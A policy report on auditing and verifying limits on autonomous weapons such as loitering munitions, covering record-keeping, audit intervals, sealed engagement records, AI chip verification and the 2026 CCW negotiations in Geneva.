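It would be unfair to treat every missing record as a breach, because a crew cannot prevent jamming. Auditors can check whether the other munitions in the same mission lost their links at about the same time. If they did, jamming is a likely explanation. If only one of six logs is missing, someone should explain why. Whatever the cause, a force could set a ceiling on the share of missing records, such as 10%, and suspend area mode above it because auditors can no longer check it.

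The better remedy is to lose fewer records. The launcher can keep the permit, software version and settings, so that auditors have them for all 600 munitions. Blycha and colleagues describe a search-and-rescue drone that keeps its records while out of contact and delivers them when the link returns. A loitering munition can't do this after it hits its target, but it could try to send a short message through another drone when it selects the target. An observation drone could also film the impact.

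A stock count also reveals munitions the unit used without declaring them, but it cannot show where they went. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction for large AI computing centers, between checking that declared uses comply with the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. Two of the methods it recommends, interviews and whistleblower programs, do not depend on logs. The audit team could interview a few crew members alone each quarter and ask what happened on the missing flights.

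### Whether three months is the right interval

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, bases the timing of its inspections on how quickly a state could turn the material into part of a bomb. The agency estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, and roughly three months to a year for low-enriched uranium. Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, because a state would first have to extract it.

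The agency's standard goals are to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within one month, spent fuel within three months and low-enriched uranium within one year. Inspectors can also attach seals and install cameras, so they don't have to rely on visits alone.

A quarterly interval suits spent fuel because extracting plutonium takes slow physical work. A software change has no such delay, since an engineer can send out an update overnight and the munition may behave differently on the next morning's first launch. In the example unit, the changed default would result in about one more munition a day selecting its own target. If the change happened at a random point in the quarter, an average of about 45 more munitions would have done so before the audit began at the end of the quarter.

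Shorter intervals would help, but auditors would have to check more launches. The unit launches 200 munitions a month, and at the same rate of breaches, four of those launches would break the rules. Auditors would need to check 105 of the 200 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. That adds up to 315 checks over three months, compared with 132 in a single quarterly audit. Even with monthly audits, a bad update could run for weeks.

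The better solution is to audit each update when it arrives and keep the quarterly audit for problems that develop slowly, such as operators who stop reading the evidence, commanders who sign ever larger permits, and surroundings that no longer resemble the test footage. Before each launch, the launcher can compare the fingerprint of the installed software with that of the approved version and block firing if they differ. This check would serve a purpose similar to that of the IAEA's seals.

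Someone still has to decide how much checking each update needs. Kelly's bill would require new tests after any "significant" software update or change in operational environment. The Coons–Reed bill would have testers examine each new or revised operating state, but would treat a "substantially similar variant" of an approved system as approved. Even in good faith, a manufacturer could describe most updates as insignificant or substantially similar.

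A test can replace much of that argument. Testers run the old and new versions of the software on the same few thousand scenes, including the lost-link cases. If both versions make the same choices, the update goes ahead, and auditors check its first 50 launches in full. If the choices differ, the update needs a new approval before use. The scenes have to stay secret from the manufacturer, whose engineers could otherwise tune the update to pass.

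Commanders will object, fairly, that they cannot wait, because an enemy who finds a new way to jam a weapon may make it useless within days. To shorten the wait, the comparison could run automatically overnight. In an emergency, a senior officer could allow an unapproved version for 72 hours in confirm mode, so that a person still approves every target.

Software updates are likely to become more frequent. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill would create a framework for deploying AI models quickly on the Pentagon's networks and a program for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The incident reports would be more useful if each one recorded the software version, because investigators could then trace a run of failures to a particular update.

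### Who should do the audit

The best-informed auditors tend to be the least independent, as the American institutions show.

| Auditor | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Can visit units and demand classified records, with some exceptions | Inside the department; the president can dismiss the holder |
| Operational test office | Has the test data and knows the weapon | Inside the department, and may have tested the same weapon |
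| Congress and GAO | Can hold hearings and withhold money, but rely on the department for records | Outside the executive |
| Outside body | Sees what the department chooses to show, plus evidence from the ground | Outside government, if it does not depend on defense contracts |

An inspector general can publish findings that are critical of the Pentagon. In May 2026, according to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's program for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for a data platform had ended and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. But the office is vulnerable. President Trump dismissed the previous Pentagon inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. The defense secretary can also stop an audit on national security grounds, though Congress must receive an explanation.

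The test office has the skills to replay footage and interpret the results. However, it would sometimes have to report that a weapon it had judged reliable was failing. The proposed cut to the office's budget would also come just as the Senate committee wants to give it more work, the Arms Control Association noted.

Congress is more independent but slower. GAO's October report on responsible AI covered ten projects but did not examine individual attacks. An outside body such as a university or a human rights group is the least likely to see classified logs, but it may have evidence the military lacks, such as survivor interviews and photographs. It can use these to compile a list of strikes that killed civilians, and auditors can check whether the unit's logs contain those strikes.

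The inspector general is the best choice to lead the audits, with specialists on loan from the test office who did not work on the weapon being audited. The defense committees in Congress should receive the full results at the same time as the defense secretary, so that nobody can hold back a bad report.

The rule should also set dates for the audits. The Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials said this was because of other priorities. Military Times reported that when the council resumed, it still had no charter specifying how often it should meet, and that GAO warned it could lapse again. Audits without a legal deadline would probably lapse too.

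### Secrecy, wartime workload and auditing to a score

An enemy could use a detailed audit. If it learned that the munitions attack for only 15 minutes after losing their link, it could jam them and hide until the 15 minutes had passed. The public version should therefore leave out settings, locations and target types, but it can still give the number of weapons audited, the number suspended and the share of records missing. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general published a partly redacted audit of American arms supplied to Israel. It left out the types of weapon but included the number with proper records, according to Military Times' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025).

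That audit also shows that record-keeping got worse during the war in Gaza. The Pentagon had records for 69% of the items that required close monitoring before the war, and for 44% by November 2024. Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel. Officials said they had been unable to track 42 deliveries containing more than four million munitions, because much of the equipment was already in use. These were inventory records for weapons given to an ally. Records of a force's own attacks may be easier to keep, since its weapons can create them automatically, but any fields that tired operators have to type in will probably also become less complete during a war.

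A busy force should therefore shrink the sample instead of cancelling the audit. One auditor can check 56 engagements in less than a week, and if 30 of the 600 broke the rules, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Units will also learn what auditors count, and the easiest way to reduce engagements outside limits is to widen the limits. A commander who signs permits for 100 square kilometers will record fewer breaches than one who keeps to the model permit's 25, but will expose more civilians to the weapon. Auditors should therefore report the size and duration of permits alongside the number of breaches. A crew may also prefer a missing log to one that shows a breach, unless an unexplained gap has consequences at least as serious.

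Punishment can make the records worse. Kelly's bill would have the Pentagon model its incident reporting on aviation safety, where the American regulator generally does not penalize pilots for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. A force could adopt the same deadline, retraining crews that report an accidental attack outside their permit and disciplining those that wait for auditors to find it. Prosecutors would still handle deliberate attacks on civilians, whether or not the crew reported them.

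## Verifying compliance between rival states

A state's own auditor can read a munition's settings, count the stock and interview the crew. A rival state's inspector would want the same access, but the weapon's owner has good reasons to refuse it. Treaty parties therefore have to verify one another's compliance with much less access than an auditor has.

### One drone, two sets of orders

The munitions in the example unit's storeroom would look the same to an inspector whether the crew planned to use them in confirm mode or area mode. If a treaty required a person to approve every target, using them in confirm mode would be lawful and using them in area mode would be a violation. The inspector also couldn't tell from the munitions whether a commander had permitted their use across 25 square kilometers for two hours or across a whole province for a week.

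The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. But no instrument can measure from outside whether a drone's software waits for human approval. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for examining the inside of a neural network cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

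Inspecting the source code would not prove compliance either. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armed forces would find such an inspection far too intrusive, and that the owner could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Turkey, for example, refuses to share source code. A US commission on AI and national security called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify it.

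A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But about 40 countries already own them, and Altmann does not expect those countries to give up their armed drones.

### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to help an attacker

An inspection that confirms a base holds no banned weapons also shows inspectors how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A treaty has to reveal enough to catch cheating without giving the inspecting side a military advantage worth exploiting.

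In their model, one state may secretly acquire a weapon while another watches it. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds within a given period with probability *λ*. If it does not succeed, the other state detects it with probability *τ*. Leaving out a small discount for future benefits, the first state has no reason to cheat if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *S* is the most the treaty can offer the state for complying, and *G* is what the state would gain from the weapon once the treaty had collapsed. The state loses *S* whether it finishes the weapon or gets caught first, because the model assumes that other states soon learn of a finished weapon.

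With invented values of 3 for *S*, 10 for *G* and 0.5 for *k*, the inequality requires the other state to have a 37.5% chance of detecting an attempt that has a 20% chance of succeeding in a year. If the chance of success is 30%, the required chance of detection is 76%. Engineers can change software quickly and reliably, so a treaty on autonomous weapons needs a high detection rate.

Verification requires a minimum level of openness. The inspected state's security sets a maximum, because beyond some point the other side would gain more by using what it had learned to fight a war than by keeping the treaty. If the minimum is above the maximum, no treaty is possible, even if both sides would be better off with one.

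Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could monitor by espionage, but Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have required because it feared revealing its military weaknesses.

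According to Coe and Vaynman, the conflict is worst when the weapon is small, quick to produce, similar to permitted equipment and kept near other secrets. Targeting software has all these properties. An inspector who read the example munition's list of vehicle types would know which vehicles to disguise, and one who saw the test results would know in what weather the software fails.

Compliance is even harder to verify in nuclear command. To confirm that a person decides whether to launch after a warning, inspectors would have to learn how launch orders are sent, and an attacker could use that knowledge to block a leader's orders from reaching the missiles.

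Better technology does not necessarily make verification easier, because it can also make espionage more effective, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) proposes a requirement called filterability, which means that inspectors can find out whether a state is complying separately from other information, and the state can check what they took away. Daley is writing about large computing centers and considers the approach unproven there against a hostile state.

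### Ways to check

| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Weapons that contradict the declared list | The size and makeup of the force | Established for tanks; untried for software modes |
| Demonstrations | A weapon that cannot do what its owner promised | How it performs on that day | Observers already attend military exercises; an owner can easily stage a result |
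| Inspections of control stations | Too few operators for the attacks a unit makes | Layout, staffing and procedures | Base inspections are established; consoles would be new |
| Sealed engagement records | Altered or missing records of approval | Little, until someone requests a record | A design from 2013, still without field tests |
| Investigation after a strike | Autonomous software in wreckage; reactions too fast for a person | How the weapon worked, and what investigators can find out | Experts have done it for chemical weapons, amid political disputes |
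| Intelligence | Secret orders and large test programs | Whatever the spying state can find | Mature, but other states cannot easily check it |

Under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, states exchange photographs of their tanks and report each type's weight and gun caliber. For autonomous weapons, a declaration could also list the functions each model performs on its own and describe what it does after losing its link to the operator. A false declaration is hard to spot at first, but later evidence can contradict it. If a government has declared that its munition ditches when it loses its link, and wreckage shows that one attacked instead, the government has to explain why.

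In a demonstration, the owner could jam a munition while observers watch it ditch. The observers should pick the munition at random, but the owner may still have loaded the approved software on the entire stock shortly before the demonstration.

Visits to control stations help mainly by showing how many people a unit has. Altmann suggests looking for swarm attacks that split into more independent groups than the operators could have controlled. If inspectors had counted six consoles, and 60 munitions then hit separate targets within two minutes, each operator would have had 12 seconds per target. This would justify an investigation but not prove a violation, because another unit might have helped.

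Inspectors could also visit weapons factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this feasible within two to four years as a way to check for especially powerful new weapons, but expects a lack of political will and the loss of privacy to be large obstacles.

Wreckage can sometimes show what an inspection before the attack could not, as with the July strike in Zaporizhzhia. However, the victim's side usually holds the wreckage, and the attacker can accuse it of planting the evidence.

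It is uncertain how much intelligence agencies could add to verification. Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that these agencies, together with routine inspections, should be able to detect any violation large enough to be a strategic threat. They reason partly that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. That argument is weaker for a software update, because engineers can do much of the testing in simulation, and an army at war can try out the rest in what looks like an ordinary attack.

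### Sealed engagement records

Inspectors cannot establish in advance that a drone will wait for human authorization, but they could check afterwards whether it did. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to do this without giving a rival live access to combat operations. Their method uses the same kind of digital fingerprint as a national audit, but an international treaty organization keeps copies of the fingerprints.

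1. During an attack, the operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. The console computes a fingerprint of this record and stores it with the time in a "glass box", a device whose design every party knows.
3. The console sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the weapon, which has its own record of when the weapon fired.
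4. Inspectors collect the fingerprints on regular visits. The state keeps the records themselves.
5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the organization requests the records of some attacks. It chooses them at random or because someone has raised doubts.

If the record still produces the same fingerprint, nobody has altered it since the attack. If the console's command came before the shot and the weapon received the fingerprint, the console and the weapon were in contact at the time.

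A common type of fingerprint is 32 bytes long, so one for each of the example unit's 600 munitions would total about 19 kilobytes a quarter. Nobody can reconstruct a video from its fingerprint, but the number and timing of the fingerprints would show a rival how often the unit attacks. The state could reduce that risk by handing them over late. A rival could also work out the contents of a short document, such as a permit, by computing the fingerprints of thousands of likely versions until one matched. The state can prevent this by adding a long random number to each document before fingerprinting it.

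Altmann expects the cost of the glass box to be negligible compared with that of the weapons, and armed forces already record their remote attacks. But an unaltered record could still show a staged scene or an operator's approval that was only a formality, and an undeclared drone would have no glass box.

A loitering munition also destroys its glass box recorder when it hits the target. Altmann proposes sending the recorded data to the control station just before the attack, but jamming would block the transmission and leave the same gap in the records as it does in a national audit.

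A treaty that allowed a commander to approve a whole mission could avoid part of this problem. The commander would seal the permit before launch, while the link still worked. Investigators could later compare its area, times and target types with the place and time of impact, which they might know from witnesses or satellite images. This would let them identify an attack outside the permit even if the munition spent its last 15 minutes out of contact. But they could not tell whether the commander had properly weighed the expected harm to civilians.

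Altmann wants researchers to test the scheme in simulations first and study systematically how a state might cheat. Governments would have to take part in tests on real hardware, as Britain and Norway did in their joint work on nuclear verification.

### What computing hardware can and cannot show

Other work concerns the chips that train and run large AI models. The 2025 proposal by Baker and colleagues has six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence largely independent of the others. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

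The proposal covers operations that use thousands of high-end chips for months, so it could help to check a rule on the largest models, including any that a military had adapted for planning or for proposing targets. Even for these models, much of the technology does not exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those most necessary for treaties are the least mature. One is a meter on the chip that counts its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

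Training a drone's software takes far less computation than training a large general-purpose model. If training a model to recognize vehicles takes 10¹⁹ operations, one high-end chip performing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about 28 hours. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a million times as many. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses.

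The technical layers also fail once the model is running in flight. A drone with a single processor has no traffic between chips to intercept. Its power use also reveals little about what it is doing. According to Ansari, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A drone's processor might draw 15 watts, whether it is looking for a road to follow or a truck to attack. If a treaty required a special security chip, the owner could replace it with an ordinary one, and the munition would destroy the evidence on impact.

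Ansari argues that verification equipment should reliably show when someone has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because no device can keep out a determined state forever. This standard is realistic for glass boxes too.

States could also verify compliance through whistleblowers and interviews. Baker and colleagues doubt that these would work for small deployments of powerful AI, because only a few people need to know about such deployments. But a munition in mass use has hundreds or thousands of operators, all of whom know whether they have to approve its attacks. Governments would find it hard to keep all of them quiet after a war. During a war, a soldier who reported to an international body could be prosecuted for espionage, so a treaty would have to protect such reports.

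### Chemical, biological and nuclear treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention has some of the strongest inspection powers of any arms treaty. Its 193 parties have their own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* (Masterson, 2021) reports that inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 98% of the world's stockpiles by 2021. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site at short notice.

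No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between the treaty's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No party had requested a formal investigation of alleged chemical weapons use under the treaty either. Governments instead asked for improvised missions, for example in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. OPCW (2025) confirmed in an October statement that its staff cannot start an investigation on their own initiative. Preparations were also incomplete, because 51 parties had not said where an inspection team could enter their territory.

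A government has several reasons not to request an inspection. It must accuse another state openly, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It may also have to reveal how it knows, and Coe and Vaynman note that disclosing evidence can make later cheating harder to detect. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without requesting an inspection.

Masterson suggests that, because nobody had ever used challenge inspections, Syria's government may have concluded that it could keep and use some chemical weapons at little risk. Syria declared 26 sites. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that in January 2026, a year after that government fell, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites may have been involved. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National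 Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* records that Syria and the OPCW were still dealing with the remains that August, when 42 munitions were destroyed.

For autonomous weapons, it would be better to choose most inspections and record checks at random, so that no state has to accuse another to start one. States could keep a right to challenge each other in urgent cases.

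Investigators of chemical attacks have also found it politically harder to identify the culprit than to prove what happened. Russia vetoed extending the joint UN–OPCW body that had blamed Syria's government for attacks. In March 2026 Russia called for ending the OPCW team that replaced that body, arguing that the organization has no mandate to assign blame (TASS's *Russia calls for ending activities of OPCW Investigation and Identification Team*). In November Ukraine published its own investigation, which concluded that Russian forces use riot-control agents on the battlefield. The OPCW's staff confirmed that the method met their standards. Britain now wants the OPCW itself to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

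Biological weapons are a closer technical comparison. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, much as the same camera and processor can guide a drone along a road or select a target. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification system, partly because of the technology and partly because negotiators disagreed over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls.

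Nuclear treaties rely on things that inspectors can count or measure, such as missiles and uranium. They can still lapse if governments lose the will to keep them. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. More encouragingly, a group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and governments later built these methods into the 1996 test-ban treaty. Engineers from rival states could similarly start testing glass boxes before their governments agree on a treaty, though Daley warns that AI leaves no time for another 20-year program.

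### How many inspections deter a cheat

If each inspection has a 20% chance of detecting a violation, four independent inspections have about a 59% chance of detecting it at least once (1 − 0.8⁴). A state that considers only gains and losses will comply if the expected penalty for cheating is larger than the expected gain.

| Inspections a year | Chance of detection | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
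|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 3 | 49% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.7 |
| 7 | 79% | 0.3 |

In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. With the invented figures used here, three inspections would be enough for the slower of the two examples from Coe and Vaynman's model, which needs 37.5%, and seven for the faster one, which needs 76%. But each extra visit also lets the inspectors see more of the base.

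This calculation assumes that the inspections are independent. Suppose half of all cheating states can defeat every inspection, for example by reloading the approved software before each announced visit, and the other half face a 40% chance of detection each time. The average chance of detection is still 20% per inspection, but four inspections now catch only 44% of cheating states. A treaty organization would therefore do better to combine a surprise visit, a random check of sealed records and an examination of wreckage than to make the same visit three times.

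False alarms also add up. If each inspection has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an honest state, four inspections a year will flag that state at least once in 19% of years. In a treaty with 20 parties and one cheat, only about one in seven flagged states would be guilty. A suspicious result should therefore lead to a closer investigation before anyone imposes a penalty.

### The case for a treaty without verification

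States regularly respect several weapons bans that have no inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann give the examples of expanding "dumdum" bullets, weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty without verification can add that it would affect what armies buy and teach, and that private groups can monitor compliance. Non-governmental organizations already do this for two other treaties through the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor.

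States that wait for perfect verification may never agree on a treaty. Altmann notes that governments that did not want to oppose arms control openly have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext. Daley describes how opponents of the nuclear test ban treated any remaining way to hide an explosion as a reason to reject the whole agreement.

Critics can point to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war but had no formal means of verification. Italy ratified it without reservations and then used chemical weapons in Ethiopia. Altmann, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, fears that without verification even honest governments would secretly keep some in case their rivals did. Weak verification could also make a treaty harder to ratify in the United States, where the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds majority. Doubts about verification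 were a major issue when the Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999.

The successful examples mostly concern weapons that armies could easily do without, so whether an unverified rule on autonomous weapons would last depends on how much military capability states would lose by obeying it. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people might survive without inspectors, because armies would still have many other ways to fight, and repeated violations would leave victims and wreckage for investigators to examine. But a duty for humans to approve every target needs something like sealed records. It would waste 150 munitions a quarter in the example unit under the jamming assumed earlier, and a rival could ignore it with little risk of detection.

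States could try keeping those records before they agree on a treaty. Altmann suggests they voluntarily lodge fingerprints of the recordings with a trusted intermediary, who could confirm on request that a recording is authentic. A government accused of letting a machine choose a target could then release its recording of the attack, and its rivals would have reason to believe nobody had edited it.

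## Choosing where to negotiate and how binding the result should be

Governments can test sealed records on their own, but only an agreement could oblige a rival to keep them. The forum they choose largely determines who can block that agreement. In the CCW, which works by consensus, any of the 128 parties can block a text. In the UN General Assembly, a majority can outvote the objectors but cannot make them join a treaty.

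### From the first meeting to the consensus report

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | CCW parties hold three informal meetings of experts |
| December 2016 | The Fifth Review Conference sets up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) |
| 2019 | The parties endorse 11 guiding principles |
| December 2021 | The Sixth Review Conference asks the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
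| November 2023 | The parties ask the GGE for "a set of elements of an instrument" |
| September 4, 2026 | The GGE adopts the elements by consensus |

The early dates come from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the 2021 wording comes from a United Nations report (2022). For years the experts agreed on little. Their July 2022 report had no provisions to prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots told that year's meeting of the parties that the CCW was deadlocked.

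The November 2023 mandate gave the experts three years and 30 days of formal meetings. Stop Killer Robots argued in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the real purpose of such a long mandate was to keep the subject away from the General Assembly, where military powers have no veto. That is a claim about motives, and the experts did eventually produce a text.

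American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft report in September, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, the United Nations transcript shows. Brazil, on behalf of 47 states, and Algeria, on behalf of the African parties, still called for negotiations based on the weakened report. Ireland counted these states as a majority of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

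### The review conference of November 16 to 21

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in Geneva that states start negotiating rules, and wanted a treaty agreed within a year, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing The Guardian. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also asked for a one-year mandate in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States had suggested in early October that states negotiate a non-binding instrument over five years, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

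On Monday, November 16, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. Before the conference, Excélsior reported that Moscow wanted to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine there. The objection forced the parties to meet informally behind closed doors for much of the week. On Thursday Russia demanded changes to the draft report, some in passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

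By Friday night delegates had a draft that would have launched negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would have codified the existing law on autonomous weapons, explored ways to implement it and, "where appropriate", developed further rules. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, based on AFP reports, quotes an anonymous diplomat as saying that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was less willing to blame Russia alone, telling journalists that "nobody's innocent" and suggesting that other countries backed Russia.

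The talks ended shortly before five on Saturday morning, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "elaborate", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, drawing on a Swiss broadcaster, has "develop", probably because it translated the French *élaborer*.

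Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had stalled deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had looked for wording everyone could accept. According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that the procedural fight had also kept the parties from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.

### What the two-year mandate leaves open

Press reports quote only fragments of the new mandate. The GGE has until 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus, and it must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. A state that opposes binding rules can therefore help write the text for two years and then object to making it binding.

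Campaigners called the mandate watered down, which is fair compared with the seven states' proposal, but it is a step forward from earlier mandates. The experts now have to elaborate the instrument itself. The 2021 mandate used the same verb, but only for "possible measures", and the 2023 mandate covered only "elements".

The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty either. In 2019, at Russia's initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. That committee, however, knew from the start that it was writing a convention. In a closer precedent, the CCW's own parties agreed in 2002 to negotiate "an instrument" on unexploded shells and other explosive remnants of war, and less than a year later they adopted it as a binding protocol. An open mandate can thus lead to binding law if no government is determined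 to prevent it, but in 2026 at least one government seems determined to do so.

Time may also be short. At its earlier pace of ten days a year, the group would have 20 days, or about 120 hours of meetings. Split equally among the 128 parties, that is less than an hour of speaking time each. The United States said in September that the work would almost certainly need more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Panama, by contrast, proposed a maximum of five days for a group that was not negotiating.

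### What states want, and why

Most of these positions come from the preparatory meeting of September 2026.

| State or organization | What it wants | Reasons it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A GGE that remains "a forum for discussions" | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own forms of control |
| United States | A multi-year process and a non-binding result | Experts still have to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons |
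| Israel | More discussion in the CCW | The agreed elements do not settle the nature of any instrument |
| Turkey | A text that records areas of agreement, and no treaty | States have existing obligations, which differ from one state to another |
| India | Enough time to keep deliberating | States face different security conditions, and rules should not stigmatize new technology |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone, and binding rules "when conditions are ripe" | Rules for new technology should develop inside the CCW |
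| Britain | A new CCW mandate with broad support | Progress depends on preserving September's consensus |
| Germany | A "meaningful instrument" in the CCW | Governments disagree too much to get everything they want at once |
| France | Binding and non-binding provisions together | Some issues, such as changes to mission limits, need more expert work |
| Austria | Negotiations on a binding protocol now | Otherwise each country will interpret the law in its own way |
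| Brazil | Negotiations on a binding protocol | Ten years of discussion have produced a sufficient basis |
| ICRC | A binding instrument, negotiated in 2027 | Users may not know who or what the weapon will strike |
| Stop Killer Robots | A binding protocol, or another procedure if consensus fails | The weapons are cheap and could spread quickly |

The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde is the source for China's phrase about ripe conditions, and she calls the country's ambiguity calculated. The ICRC gave the 2027 date in August and explains its reason in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

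The Guardian's account of November, as relayed by Antena 3, is hard to reconcile with what some of the states said themselves. It lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as opponents of a new binding law, but also reports that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Turkey was certainly an opponent. According to the United Nations transcript of September 4, it had said on record that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. France took a compromise position. It told the preparatory meeting that the next mandate could be one for negotiations, and AFP reported that it was seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. Norway and Switzerland, which both want a treaty, were open to a similar mixture.

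Much of the disagreement is about the order of work. The United States wants experts to settle the difficult questions before anyone writes rules. Norway and the ICRC want to settle them during negotiations, because delegations have little reason to compromise until they are negotiating a text. The GGE's history supports Norway's view. The group made most of its progress after its chair gave it a draft to debate in 2024.

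Singapore raised a more serious objection. Its delegate said a premature treaty "would not be the gold standard that the world requires", because a treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective. Austria's concern about diverging interpretations is the best answer. Without common rules, those states will each decide what the law permits, and their practice may be hard to reverse by the time they feel ready to negotiate.

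### What 163 votes show

On October 29, 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The ICRC describes it as a "call by 163 states". The votes on this subject have barely changed since 2023, although the content of the resolutions has changed.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
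| Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| Committee, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| Full Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the GGE's elements, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of rules |

The figures come from the United Nations (2023), Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and Excélsior.

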